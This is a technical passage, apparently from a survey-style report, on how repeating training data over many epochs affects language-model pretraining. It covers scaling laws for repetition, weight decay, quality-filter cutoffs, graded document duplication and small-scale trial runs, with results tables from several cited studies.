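The team fitted the law to models with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. The law explained 95% of the variance in the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-token formula. A version with four fitted constants explained over 99%. In that version the penalty grows as R^1.7, so each pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

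Independent measurements support the more detailed version. Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens of web text and measured how many epochs gave the lowest loss. The last column of this table comes from minimizing the four-constant law with its published coefficients:

| Model size | Best number of epochs, measured | Best number of epochs, calculated |
|---|---|---|
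| 127 million | 15.3 | 16 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 11 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 7 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 3 |

The two teams' results agree well, given that they used different web text, optimizers and weight decay, but the agreement doesn't extend to every set-up. The simple law gives a P of 0.0029 when fitted to the older runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, about an eighth of the 0.023 from the FineWeb runs. In one of the older experiments, a model of 146 million parameters did best after 59 passes over only 100 million tokens. The paper does not explain why those models resisted overfitting much better, so a developer should estimate P from small runs with the planned training recipe.

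The new law also changes how to spend extra compute on a fixed amount of text. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting more of it into epochs than into parameters, but with the corrected baseline, their own data supports larger models and fewer epochs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A model with 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs, the best setup under the old formula, reached a perplexity of 19.3. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs, the best setup under the new law, reached 17.7.

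### Tokens per parameter

Chai and Xiong studied how the value of repeats changes with the length of training. Their main grid has five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. They did single-epoch runs at every size, so they could read U_eq off a measured curve instead of a fitted law.

A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text in every case, with η between 0.87 and 1.02. The value of later passes depended on the training budget. At eight epochs, η was zero or below with 5 training tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 with 300 tokens per parameter.

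They define the critical number of epochs as the point where η falls to one half. It follows approximately

critical epochs = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24,

with hardly any further effect of model size. The measured values are about 4 to 5 epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 at 300. D includes the repeats, so 300 training tokens per parameter over ten epochs means 30 unique ones.

In a compute-optimal run with about 20 tokens per parameter, training for four epochs raises the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte compared with training on fresh text. But the repeated tokens are then worth only a little more than half as much as fresh ones, because even a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in tokens.

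The extra loss from repeating tokens instead of using fresh ones depends mainly on z = R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N is the number of parameters, including embeddings, and U is the number of unique tokens. In the grid, it was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte.

The same variable explains why studies disagree about the effect of model size. When the amount of unique text is fixed, z grows with the model and larger models tolerate fewer epochs, but z hardly changes when the text grows in proportion to the model. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

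Chai and Xiong note that their upward trend conflicts with another 2026 study, by Qin and colleagues, which found that repeats lose value as tokens per parameter increase. They attribute the conflict to that study's use of a fitted law, because a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in effective tokens where the loss curve is flat. When they inverted a fitted law on their own grid, their upward trend disappeared. But Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for each run, while Chai and Xiong used none, so the fitted law may not fully explain the conflict.

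The effect of repeating data also depends on the order of training and the type of text. Training on each chunk of data several times in a row gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than going through the whole set before repeating any of it. Code could be repeated fewer times than books without harm. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass reduced the loss by 0.154 bits per byte with 16 passes, but slightly increased it with four or fewer.

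### What stronger regularization buys

Regularization is any technique for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. Weight decay is usually set to 0.1.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that raising weight decay to 1.0 lowers the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. Under the four-constant law, the best number of epochs for a 1-billion-parameter model with 1 billion unique tokens then rises from about 5 to about 10. Strong weight decay also raises the loss when the model sees each token only once, so it helps only after enough repetition. With 250 million unique tokens, that took more than roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs of compute.

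Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a developer can train a model on a fixed set of text with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text from DCLM. With the usual weight decay, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss on held-out text, and the best model's loss was about 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for one of 1.4 billion. With these settings, larger models always had lower loss, and the fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.43 as model size goes to infinity. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones, so regularization did not make unlimited repetition useful.

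Ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained separately on the same text, lowered the loss further. Three models of 300 million parameters reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. For large ensembles, each member should train for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, because averaging cancels part of each member's overfitting. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large members gave a loss of 3.17.

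To express these gains in data, the team calculated how many unique tokens the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Data efficiency, trained models | Data efficiency, extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay, one model | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The baseline already used the best number of epochs for the usual recipe, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition. The team repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, far fewer than a selected web corpus contains. Its fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more data, but the figures for trained models are more reliable than this extrapolation.

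The gains also require a great deal of compute. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and took about 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, roughly ten thousand times the compute-optimal budget for 200 million tokens. Running five models also takes a lot of compute, but distillation can reduce this by training a new model on text generated by the old ones, here mixed with the original data. A single 300-million-parameter model distilled from an ensemble of eight models of the same size kept 83% of that ensemble's improvement.

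In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because the single model used the original training settings. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Higher weight decay did not help in this test.

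### Planning for 4, 10, 40 and 100 epochs

From their runs on 1 billion tokens, Chai and Xiong estimate that loss is lowest after about 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51 epochs. Solving for U/N gives the number of unique tokens per parameter at which each number of epochs is best:

| Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | Model size for 1 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 trillion |
| 10 | 5 | 210 billion |
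| 40 | 73 | 14 billion |
| 100 | 440 | 2.3 billion |

A model larger than the one shown would reach its lowest loss sooner and then start to overfit. These limits are for training without weight decay, and the last passes before them may not be worth their compute. The rule comes from runs with 0.5 to 8 unique tokens per parameter, so the lower two rows are extrapolations. They may be too strict, since a 59-million-parameter model with 17 unique tokens per parameter showed no rise in loss after 64 epochs, while the rule predicts its lowest loss at 19 epochs.

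A developer who trains on the selected text for 4 epochs can assume that it is worth between 2.8 and 3.7 times its unique size. The lower figure is for an η of 0.6, which is typical of short runs in the grid, and the higher figure comes from the original formula. Four epochs are unlikely to do harm unless the model has more parameters than the selected set has tokens.

Ten epochs are worth perhaps 5.5 to 7.8 U in a long run with about 30 unique tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal run of ten epochs has only about 2 unique tokens per parameter. Its loss is lowest after about 6 epochs, so a developer should stop earlier or raise the weight decay.

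At 40 epochs, the safe assumption is that the gains have almost ended. The original formula gives 15 U, which is optimistic for most models. In the runs on 1 billion tokens, a second pass lowered the loss of the 59-million-parameter model by 0.041 bits per byte, while going from 16 to 32 passes lowered it by only 0.004. By then, the loss of larger models on the same text was already rising.

A developer should not count on any benefit from increasing training from 40 epochs to 100. Even under the original formula, the last 60 epochs are worth only 1.2 U, or 2% of the value of the same number of fresh tokens. A larger model with strong weight decay, an ensemble or additional text would be a better use of the compute.

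For a fixed selected set, doubling the model size reduces the number of epochs that gives the lowest loss by about 30%. A run of 15 trillion tokens on the top 10% of Nemotron-CC takes 24 epochs. By Chai and Xiong's rule, an 8-billion-parameter model would reach its lowest loss after about 42 epochs, so it would still be improving when the run ended. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach its lowest loss after about 14 epochs and would end the run overfitted unless the developer used stronger regularization.

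## Repeating a selected subset or reading more of the corpus

Once a model has trained on all the selected text, a developer can repeat that text, which loses value with each pass, or add lower-scoring text, which is less useful even on the first pass. The effective-token formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much better the selected text must be for repeating it to help more than adding new text.

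### The break-even value of a selected token

Take a pool of 10 trillion tokens and its best 10%, which is 1 trillion. The developer trains the same model for the same number of tokens on one set or the other. If a selected token is worth v average tokens from the pool, repeating the selected set is the better choice when

v × D′(selected) > D′(pool),

where D′ is the number of effective tokens. The break-even value of v is therefore D′(pool) / D′(selected).

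With a budget of 10 trillion tokens, the model reads the whole pool once, so D′(pool) is 10 trillion. It reads the selected set ten times, which is 9 repeats. With Muennighoff's R* of 15.4, D′(selected) in trillions is

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−9/15.4)) = 7.8,

and the break-even value is 10 / 7.8 = 1.28. Larger budgets follow the same steps, except that the model then repeats the pool as well:

| Training tokens | Passes over the selected set | Effective tokens, selected | Passes over the pool | Effective tokens, pool | Break-even value |
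|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 | 7.8 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1.28 |
| 30 trillion | 30 | 14.1 trillion | 3 | 28.8 trillion | 2.05 |
| 100 trillion | 100 | 16.4 trillion | 10 | 78.2 trillion | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.4 trillion | Unlimited | 164 trillion | 10 |

With unlimited training, each set is worth 16.4 times its own size, so the break-even value equals the selection ratio of 10, regardless of R*.

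Published compute multipliers suggest rough values for v. Without repetition, a model trained on D selected tokens matches a model of the same size trained on v × D average tokens. The second model takes v times the compute to train, so v is the compute multiplier. For the top 10% of Nemotron-CC, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* measured an average multiplier of 1.9 with the DCLM classifier and 4.7 with BETR. If these values held for the 10-trillion-token pool, repeating the DCLM selection would stop being better than reading more of the corpus at about 26 trillion training tokens, and repeating the BETR selection would do so at just under 100 trillion.

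Both figures are probably too high. The multipliers come from far smaller runs, in which the best cutoff became looser as compute grew. The effective-token formula also leaves out overfitting. By the rule Chai and Xiong fitted to models without weight decay, a 70-billion-parameter model would reach its lowest loss after about 17 passes over 1 trillion tokens, so 30 or 100 passes would give a higher loss.

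The calculation also assumes that both sets lose value at the same rate with repetition, although a narrow selection may be less varied and lose value faster. The rate itself is uncertain. With an R* of 7.8, the estimate from FineWeb, the break-even values for the three finite budgets rise to 1.58, 3.2 and 7.2. With an R* of 23.8, the highest of the estimates, they fall to 1.18, 1.64 and 3.5.

### Image-text models and the decay of utility

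Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first described this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and imitated the filter used to build LAION, a well-known public dataset. This filter keeps a pair if an existing CLIP model rates the image and caption as similar enough. About 10% of the pairs passed.

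After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered subset scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher over 18 tasks than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. Its lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples the model trained on the pool was better. By that point, each pair had been used about 35 times in the filtered run and 3.5 times in the unfiltered run.

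Other cutoffs followed the same pattern. When the team ranked the pool by CLIP score, the strictest cutoffs did best at 32 million samples and the top 40% did worst. At 640 million samples, the order reversed.

To predict such reversals, they started from the usual power law for the error after n samples,

y = a × n^b + d,

where b is negative and d is the error that no amount of data removes. A more negative b means that the data is more useful. They assumed that the exponent weakens every time the model sees the same sample, so that after k earlier viewings it is

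b × δ^k,

with δ between 0 and 1. Each pass then multiplies the removable part of the error by the growth in n, raised to that pass's exponent. If b is −0.18 and δ is 0.86, for example, the second pass lowers the removable error by 10%, and the tenth lowers it by only 0.5%.

Goyal and colleagues fitted this law separately to four slices of the pool, from the top 10% down to the 30–40% slice. They used a ranking that compares each image with its caption after hiding any text in the image. For accuracy on ImageNet, b was −0.18 in the best slice and −0.10 in the worst of the four. After four passes over the best slice, another pass was less useful than a first pass over the worst one.

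They also worked out a rule for combining slices. For p slices of equal size, the combined exponent is the average of the slices' exponents, and each slice takes p times as many repeats to lose half its utility. Combining two slices with a δ of 0.86 would therefore raise δ to √0.86, or 0.93. With this rule, they could predict a combination's results without training on it. They predicted that the best choice was the top 10% up to 100 million samples, the top 20% between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Their measurements at 32 million and 640 million samples agreed with these predictions.

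The rule for combining slices depends on how CLIP is trained. Training compares each image with the captions of other images, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. The team therefore warned that with a pool ten times larger, the reversal might come much later than 40 passes. Language model training involves no such comparisons, so there is less reason to expect the same rule to hold for text.

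Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested the decaying exponent on language models in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. On runs with quality-filtered text, the decaying exponent fitted the first half of training very well, with a weighted R² of 0.94. But its predictions for the second half were worse than a constant guess, with an R² of −0.64, while a formula based on effective tokens reached 0.71. At least for text, this result counts against Goyal and colleagues' argument that effective tokens cannot describe data of mixed quality. Neither formula worked well for choosing how much of the training should use the filtered text. The typical error was a factor of 2.4 with the decaying exponent and 3 with effective tokens.

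### Ten passes over filtered web text

For language models, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared a reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web dataset with rule-based cleaning and deduplication, with DCLM-Baseline, the top-scoring 10% of its documents. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text gave better results than one pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text across several orders of magnitude of compute, as long as they raised the weight decay.

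Their largest experiment used models of 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens. The table gives the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

| Passes over DCLM-Baseline text | Unique tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
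| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At ten passes, doubling the weight decay raised the score from 0.489 to 0.523, which recovered a little over half of the drop caused by repetition. The remaining gap to 0.550 comes from having 25 billion selected tokens instead of 252 billion. The comparison with RefinedWeb was fair in this respect, since the team checked that the usual weight decay was the best setting for a single pass over RefinedWeb.

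Fang and colleagues suggest scaling weight decay with the square root of the number of passes. For ten passes, that is about 3.2 times the usual value, but in the table, doubling worked better than tripling. A developer could treat the value from this rule as the upper end of the range to try.

These runs were a hard test of repetition because, with ten passes, the model had only 2 unique tokens per parameter. The law that Chai and Xiong fitted to smaller models without weight decay predicts that such repetition raises loss by about 0.10 bits per byte, ten times the increase from four passes in a compute-optimal run. Fang and colleagues found that with more training tokens per parameter, DCLM-Baseline could be repeated more times before its score fell to that of RefinedWeb. With a larger model and the same number of tokens, it could be repeated fewer times.

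They expect, however, that a couple of passes over RefinedWeb will beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline when data is much scarcer than compute.

Training could reach that limit sooner because of near-duplicates in the dataset. The test runs repeated small samples of DCLM-Baseline, and a small random sample contains few near-duplicates. A version of the dataset built from a small part of the crawl had 33% near-duplicates, while one built from 20 times as many crawl files had 83%. Ten passes over the full dataset would therefore show the model many pages far more than ten times. In the 12.6-billion-parameter runs with the usual weight decay, a deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline scored 1.7 points lower than the original after one pass but 0.5 points higher after ten.

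### Why both findings can be true

Goyal's and Fang's experiments share one comparison, between ten passes over the best tenth of the data and one pass over all of it. Both teams found that the selected tenth gave better results. In Goyal's experiments, the unfiltered pool did better only with a training budget 3.5 times larger, which is beyond the range that Fang and colleagues tested.

In the worked example, the same value of v can produce both results. Increasing the budget from 10 trillion to 35 trillion tokens raises the break-even value from 1.28 to about 2.2. If a selected token is worth 1.7 average ones, selection is better at the smaller budget and worse at the larger one. The example's constants come from text, so they do not apply exactly to CLIP.

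The training recipe also affected the crossover point. Fang and colleagues adapted the weight decay to the number of passes, and without this adjustment the repeated text could do worse than RefinedWeb within the range they tested. On the other hand, RefinedWeb had already been cleaned with rules, so DCLM-Baseline started with a smaller advantage than it would have had over a raw crawl.

Goyal's main experiment used the same CLIP architecture throughout, so model size cannot explain the reversal. But looser cutoffs also did better as compute increased in the BETR experiments, which repeated no data. A developer who enlarges both the model and the training run therefore has to account for both repetition and the effect seen in BETR.

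### The crossover in language models

Sedova and colleagues observed the reversal directly in text data. They ranked DCLM documents with the DCLM classifier and trained models of about 100 million parameters on mixtures of a high-scoring band and general DCLM text. For each band, they varied its share of the training tokens from 10% to 100% and recorded the best loss.

With the smallest amount of text, the band between the 95th and 99th percentiles was best up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader band from the 90th to the 99th percentile overtook it. At 30 billion tokens, the broader band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens.

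Increasing the text in each band fivefold delayed the crossover to about 14 billion training tokens. With a tenfold increase, the stricter band was still ahead at 30 billion. When the team cut all the bands to about the same size, so that the models repeated them equally often, the strictest band gave the best results at every stage of training. The crossover therefore came from repetition, not from a flaw in the ranking.

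However, five times as much text delayed the crossover less than threefold, so it did not come after a constant number of passes. Its timing may also depend on the measure, which was loss on the classifier's reference text. The team kept weight decay at 0.01 throughout, and stronger regularization might have kept the narrow bands ahead for longer. In larger experiments, Mohri and colleagues found that even the unfiltered crawl eventually came out ahead.

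Many practical runs stop well before any such crossover. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) studied German, which has far less web text than English. They kept the 5% of documents in their pool that classifiers rated as coherent, informative and educational, a core of 28 billion tokens. A 350-million-parameter model trained on this core for 3.6 passes averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for a model trained once on 100 billion random tokens. With a billion parameters, the lead was 5.1 points. At 200 billion training tokens, or 7.2 passes over the core, the smaller model still scored well above one trained only on new random text.

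Training on 50 billion random tokens before switching to the core gave 37.6%, so the lower-scoring text did not help even at the start of training. The comparison somewhat favours the core, because the team trained a separate tokenizer for each dataset. The core's tokenizer needed fewer tokens per word, so the same number of training tokens covered about 13% more words. All these runs also used at least 100 training tokens per parameter, which makes repetition less harmful.

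The effective-token formula gives a break-even value of only 1.06 for 3.6 passes and 1.18 for 7.2 passes, so the selected text has to be better than random text, but only modestly. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model for 4.8 passes over another team's selection of 21 billion tokens, and it averaged 33.1%, less than the random baseline. Repetition can hardly be the main cause, since 4.8 passes raise the break-even value only to 1.10. The selected text was probably no more useful than random text for these benchmarks. The researchers attribute the low score to the weaker models used to rate the text's quality.

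Some developers already prefer a few repeats to a looser cutoff. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on four passes over about 570 billion tokens from a high-quality part of a later Nemotron-CC release. Based on their earlier results, the developers chose this over a single pass through a larger, lower-quality corpus. The break-even value for four passes is about 1.07.

### Testing the choice with small runs

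A short trial favours strict cutoffs if it repeats the selected text less often than the planned run will. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error in *Repetition Mismatch*. They mixed FineWeb with a small, clean source, either WikiText (117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles) or 120 million tokens of medical abstracts from PubMed. They then searched for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the clean source.

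For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a planned run of 3.7 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or about 5 passes over it. In a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens (232 million), the best mixture was 100% WikiText, because the trial was short enough to repeat WikiText only twice. The same mixture in the full run would have required 32 passes.

The remedy is to shrink the clean source by the same factor as the run. If the planned run has T tokens and takes a share h of them from a source of n tokens, it makes T × h / n passes over that source. A trial that is S times smaller, with only n/S tokens of the source, makes

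(T/S × h) / (n/S) = T × h / n

passes, the same number as the full run.

With this correction, the trial at a sixteenth of the length came within 10 percentage points of the best WikiText share, compared with an error of 85 points without it. For PubMed, the error fell from 70 points to 15. The team also tried fitting a line through the results of trials of several lengths and extending it to the full run. These are the errors for the largest model with WikiText:

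| Trial lengths used | Tokens, as a share of the planned run | Error without matched repetition | Error with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6% | 85 points | 10 points |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 44% | 5 points | 22 points |
| 1/16 to 1/2 | 94% | 1 point | 11 points |

Matching the repetition is thus most useful when a developer can run trials at only one length. Ordinary trials at two lengths are enough to show the trend, and at three or four lengths they gave the better answer for this model. The percentages cover one run at each length, but comparing mixtures requires a separate run for each mixture. Trying sixteen mixtures at a sixteenth of the planned run's length uses as many tokens as the planned run.

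The correction failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. With WikiText, the error was 55 points after the correction, compared with 25 for the uncorrected trial. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText was too little for it to learn from. A single trial was also not enough when the team mixed WikiText, PubMed and FineWeb. For a 757-million-parameter model, the single-trial estimate was 85% FineWeb when the best share was 65%, but adding a second trial length corrected this.

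Chai and Xiong's work suggests why the corrected trials can wrongly favour fresh text. Zhou and colleagues shortened the run but kept the model at full size, so the trial matched the full run's number of passes but had only a sixteenth of its unique tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's law, the harm from repetition depends on both, so the trial exaggerates it. Chai and Xiong advise scaling the unique data with the model when applying a number of epochs chosen at one model size to another.

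Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They repeated mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text up to seven times within a larger body of fresh web text, keeping the number of training tokens per parameter fixed. The best number of passes rose slightly with model size, so a number that is safe for a small model should also be safe for a larger one. It varied more between subjects, with about five passes best for mathematics and fewer for the other three. Text with a lower loss tolerated more passes in these runs, whereas Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text tolerated fewer. A trial should therefore use the same kind of text as the planned run.

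A developer can keep all these ratios constant by shrinking the model, the training run and the corpus by the same factor. Suppose the plan is to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 15 trillion tokens on some part of Nemotron-CC. A trial at a twentieth of the scale would train a 400-million-parameter model for 750 billion tokens, with a random 315-billion-token sample standing in for the full corpus. The top 10% of that sample is 31.5 billion tokens, which would be used 24 times, as in the full run. Because the model and the run are both 20 times smaller, each trial takes 1/400 of the planned compute. Testing four cutoffs with three weight decay settings each would add 3% to the total.

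The trial still has two biases. Small models tend to do better with stricter cutoffs even without repetition, so the developer should run the trial with two model sizes and check whether the best cutoff is looser for the larger model. Random sampling also separates near-copies of the same page, so the trial is less repetitive than the full run. Fang and colleagues avoid this by keeping or dropping all the near-copies of a document together.

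## Using good documents more often without a single cutoff

A cutoff treats all documents above it alike. If a run makes ten passes over the selected text, the model trains on a document just above the cutoff ten times, as often as on the best document in the corpus, and never trains on one just below it. A developer can instead include more copies of better documents, save the best text for the end of training, or have a language model rewrite good documents so that their content is repeated in different words.

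### A number of copies for each document

DCLM-Baseline already repeats some documents more than others, because its builders removed duplicates within each part of the crawl but not across parts. Fang and colleagues tested whether a document's number of copies is related to its quality. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens (3.6% of the dataset) chosen in several ways, and averaged the scores over the same 22 tasks as in their other experiments, here on a scale up to 100.

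A uniform random sample scored 44.4. It contains few duplicates but favours widely copied pages, since each copy is another chance to be drawn. Deduplicating before sampling removed this preference and lowered the score to 41.7. Taking one copy of each page that had at least seven near-copies gave 45.8, even though this rule discards over 96% of the documents. Widely copied pages are therefore better than average, but training on all their copies lowers the score. A sample that kept or dropped each group of near-copies as a whole, preserving the dataset's natural duplication, scored only 34.1.

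Count manipulation lets the number of copies the model reads differ from the number in the dataset. It ranks each document by classifier score and by number of copies, and uses the worse of the two ranks. A function then turns this rank into a target number of copies, n. If the dataset holds c copies of a document, the method tries n times to add each copy, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/c. The expected total is c × n × 1/c = n.

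The choice of function determines the policy. A step function gives an ordinary cutoff, while a linear one gives a document more copies the higher it ranks. Fang and colleagues compared them with plenty of text and with much less:

| Selection of 138 billion tokens | From 3.8 trillion tokens | From 280 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 44.4 | not tested |
| Natural duplication preserved | 34.1 | 34.1 |
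| As many different documents as the policy allows | 46.1 (one copy each) | 40.4 (about three copies each) |
| Only the best documents, with equal copies | 44.6 (four copies) | 40.4 (five copies) |
| More copies for better documents | 46.0 (up to four) | 41.2 (up to five) |

With 3.8 trillion tokens, there were enough good documents to fill the run with single copies, so extra copies only displaced other good documents. The 280-billion-token set kept its duplicates, so it contained far less unique text. Filling 138 billion tokens from it required using each document about three times on average, so the developer could only choose which ones to repeat more.

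The graded policy makes sense because each additional copy of a document is less useful than the one before. Replacing the last copy of a weak document with another copy of a strong one therefore helps until the two copies are equally useful, so the best number of copies rises gradually with quality. The measured advantage is small, however, at 0.8 points, and has no error bars.

Graded repetition shifts training tokens from weaker documents to stronger ones without adding new text. It stops helping when another copy of a strong document would improve the model no more than an unused weaker document would.

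### Predicting the best mix of quality levels

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, proposed a formula for this balance. The team, mostly at the technology company ByteDance, ranked a deduplicated web corpus by the average of two classifier scores and split it into six buckets: the top 5%, the next 15% and four of 20% each. Their sampling function, LayerMix, takes a share w of the training tokens for each bucket. If the run has K training tokens and a bucket holds S_d, the model makes

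R_d = w_d × K / S_d

passes over that bucket. When the result is below 1, LayerMix draws part of the bucket and uses it once, so R_d counts as 1. If the run is as long as the corpus and the top 5% receives 80% of the training tokens, for example, the model reads that bucket 16 times.

The law then adds up the information that the model gains from all buckets:

info = Σ f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λ R_d / log K)).

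M_d is the number of unique tokens drawn from bucket d, and f_d is the information per token. In the fit, a token in each bucket held about 40% as much information as a token in the bucket above. The rate λ rises with the logarithm of model size, so a larger model exhausts a document in fewer passes. The loss on five benchmarks falls as info^(−0.044).

The team fitted the law to 27 training runs, using three recipes and models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Its loss predictions for other recipes, and for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens, were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most. Because the exponent is so small, an error of 0.15% in the loss corresponds to an error of about 3% in the information, and one of 0.96% to more than 20%. Across 25 unseen recipes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured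 loss was 0.76, which is high enough to reject poor recipes but too low to choose between similar ones.

Liu and colleagues used the law to search 100,000 recipes for each combination of model size and training length, with a corpus of 500 billion tokens. The passes in this table follow from their shares:

| Model | Training tokens | Share from top 5% | Share from next 15% | Passes over top 5% | Passes over next 15% |
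|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 20 | 6.6 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | 7 | 1.8 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 16 | 5.2 |

In a longer run, the best bucket supplies a smaller share of the tokens but still gets more passes. The larger model makes fewer passes over it than the smaller one. Neither model takes more than a trace of its tokens from the bottom 60% of the corpus, even when it trains on twice as many tokens as the corpus contains. The law therefore still implies a loose cutoff, above which better documents are repeated more often.

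The search allowed only recipes that gave each bucket at least as large a share as the next bucket down. In both trillion-token recipes the first two shares are almost equal, so the search had probably reached this limit. Without the limit, the recipe that the law predicts to be best might use fewer passes over the top 5%. Like the effective-token formula, the law cannot predict overfitting.

### How often a scarce source should recur

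Sixteen or twenty passes is far more than the four usually recommended, but that recommendation comes from runs that repeated all their text. Sedova and colleagues studied mixtures that repeat only a small target source. In one set of experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with an effectively unlimited supply of English. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

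They credit the fresh English text, which keeps improving the model and limits overfitting to the repeated part. Their law for the number of effective tokens has the same structure:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D′,

where h is the target source's share of training, D′ is its effective size under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, and τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one. The second term levels off with repetition, but the first keeps growing.

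The best share can be very small. With 50 million German tokens, it fell from 9.5% of training for a model of 101 million parameters to 1.9% for one of 539 million. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss on German. The law's median choice of share wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best measured mixture, while a law that ignored repetition wasted 88%. The best shares minimize loss on the target source alone, so a developer who wants a general model should treat them as upper limits.

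In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80% of their models' training tokens from a scarce source of 100 million tokens and the rest from general web text. They trained a separate model to completion for each number of passes over the scarce source, so more passes also meant a longer run.

The best number of passes depended strongly on model size. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters. At 520 million, 8 passes gave the lower loss in all twelve paired comparisons, by about 0.5 nats (loss measured in natural logarithms), and used half as many training tokens. On court decisions, using the number of passes that was best for an 80-million-parameter model raised the 520-million-parameter model's loss by 2.5 nats, which multiplies its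 perplexity by 12.

They described the pattern with a simple curve,

L = A + B × r^(−1/2) + P × N × r,

where r is the number of passes, N is the model size, and A can differ for each size. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best r proportional to N^(−2/3), so doubling the model size lowers it by 37%. Fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters, the curve picked counts for 200-million-parameter models that were within 0.01 nats of the best ones measured. But for Proof-Pile-2 at 520 million parameters, it chose 4 passes when 8 was better.

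A safer use of small models is to draw up a shortlist. Wang and Kanamori extrapolated the loss at each count from three small model sizes and kept the three most promising counts. For both medical abstracts and court decisions, the shortlist contained the best of seven counts at 520 million parameters. This takes about 66% less compute than testing all seven at that size.

The best number of passes falls as the model grows because the source stays at 100 million tokens. When Li and colleagues lengthened training as model size increased, the best number rose slightly instead.

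Repeating a few documents many times can harm a model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of training to repeated documents that were no better than the rest, and varied how many documents shared that 10%. For a model of 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens. That model performed only as well as one trained with two-thirds of the compute and no repeats. Both a few passes over a large set and thousands of passes over a tiny one did less harm.

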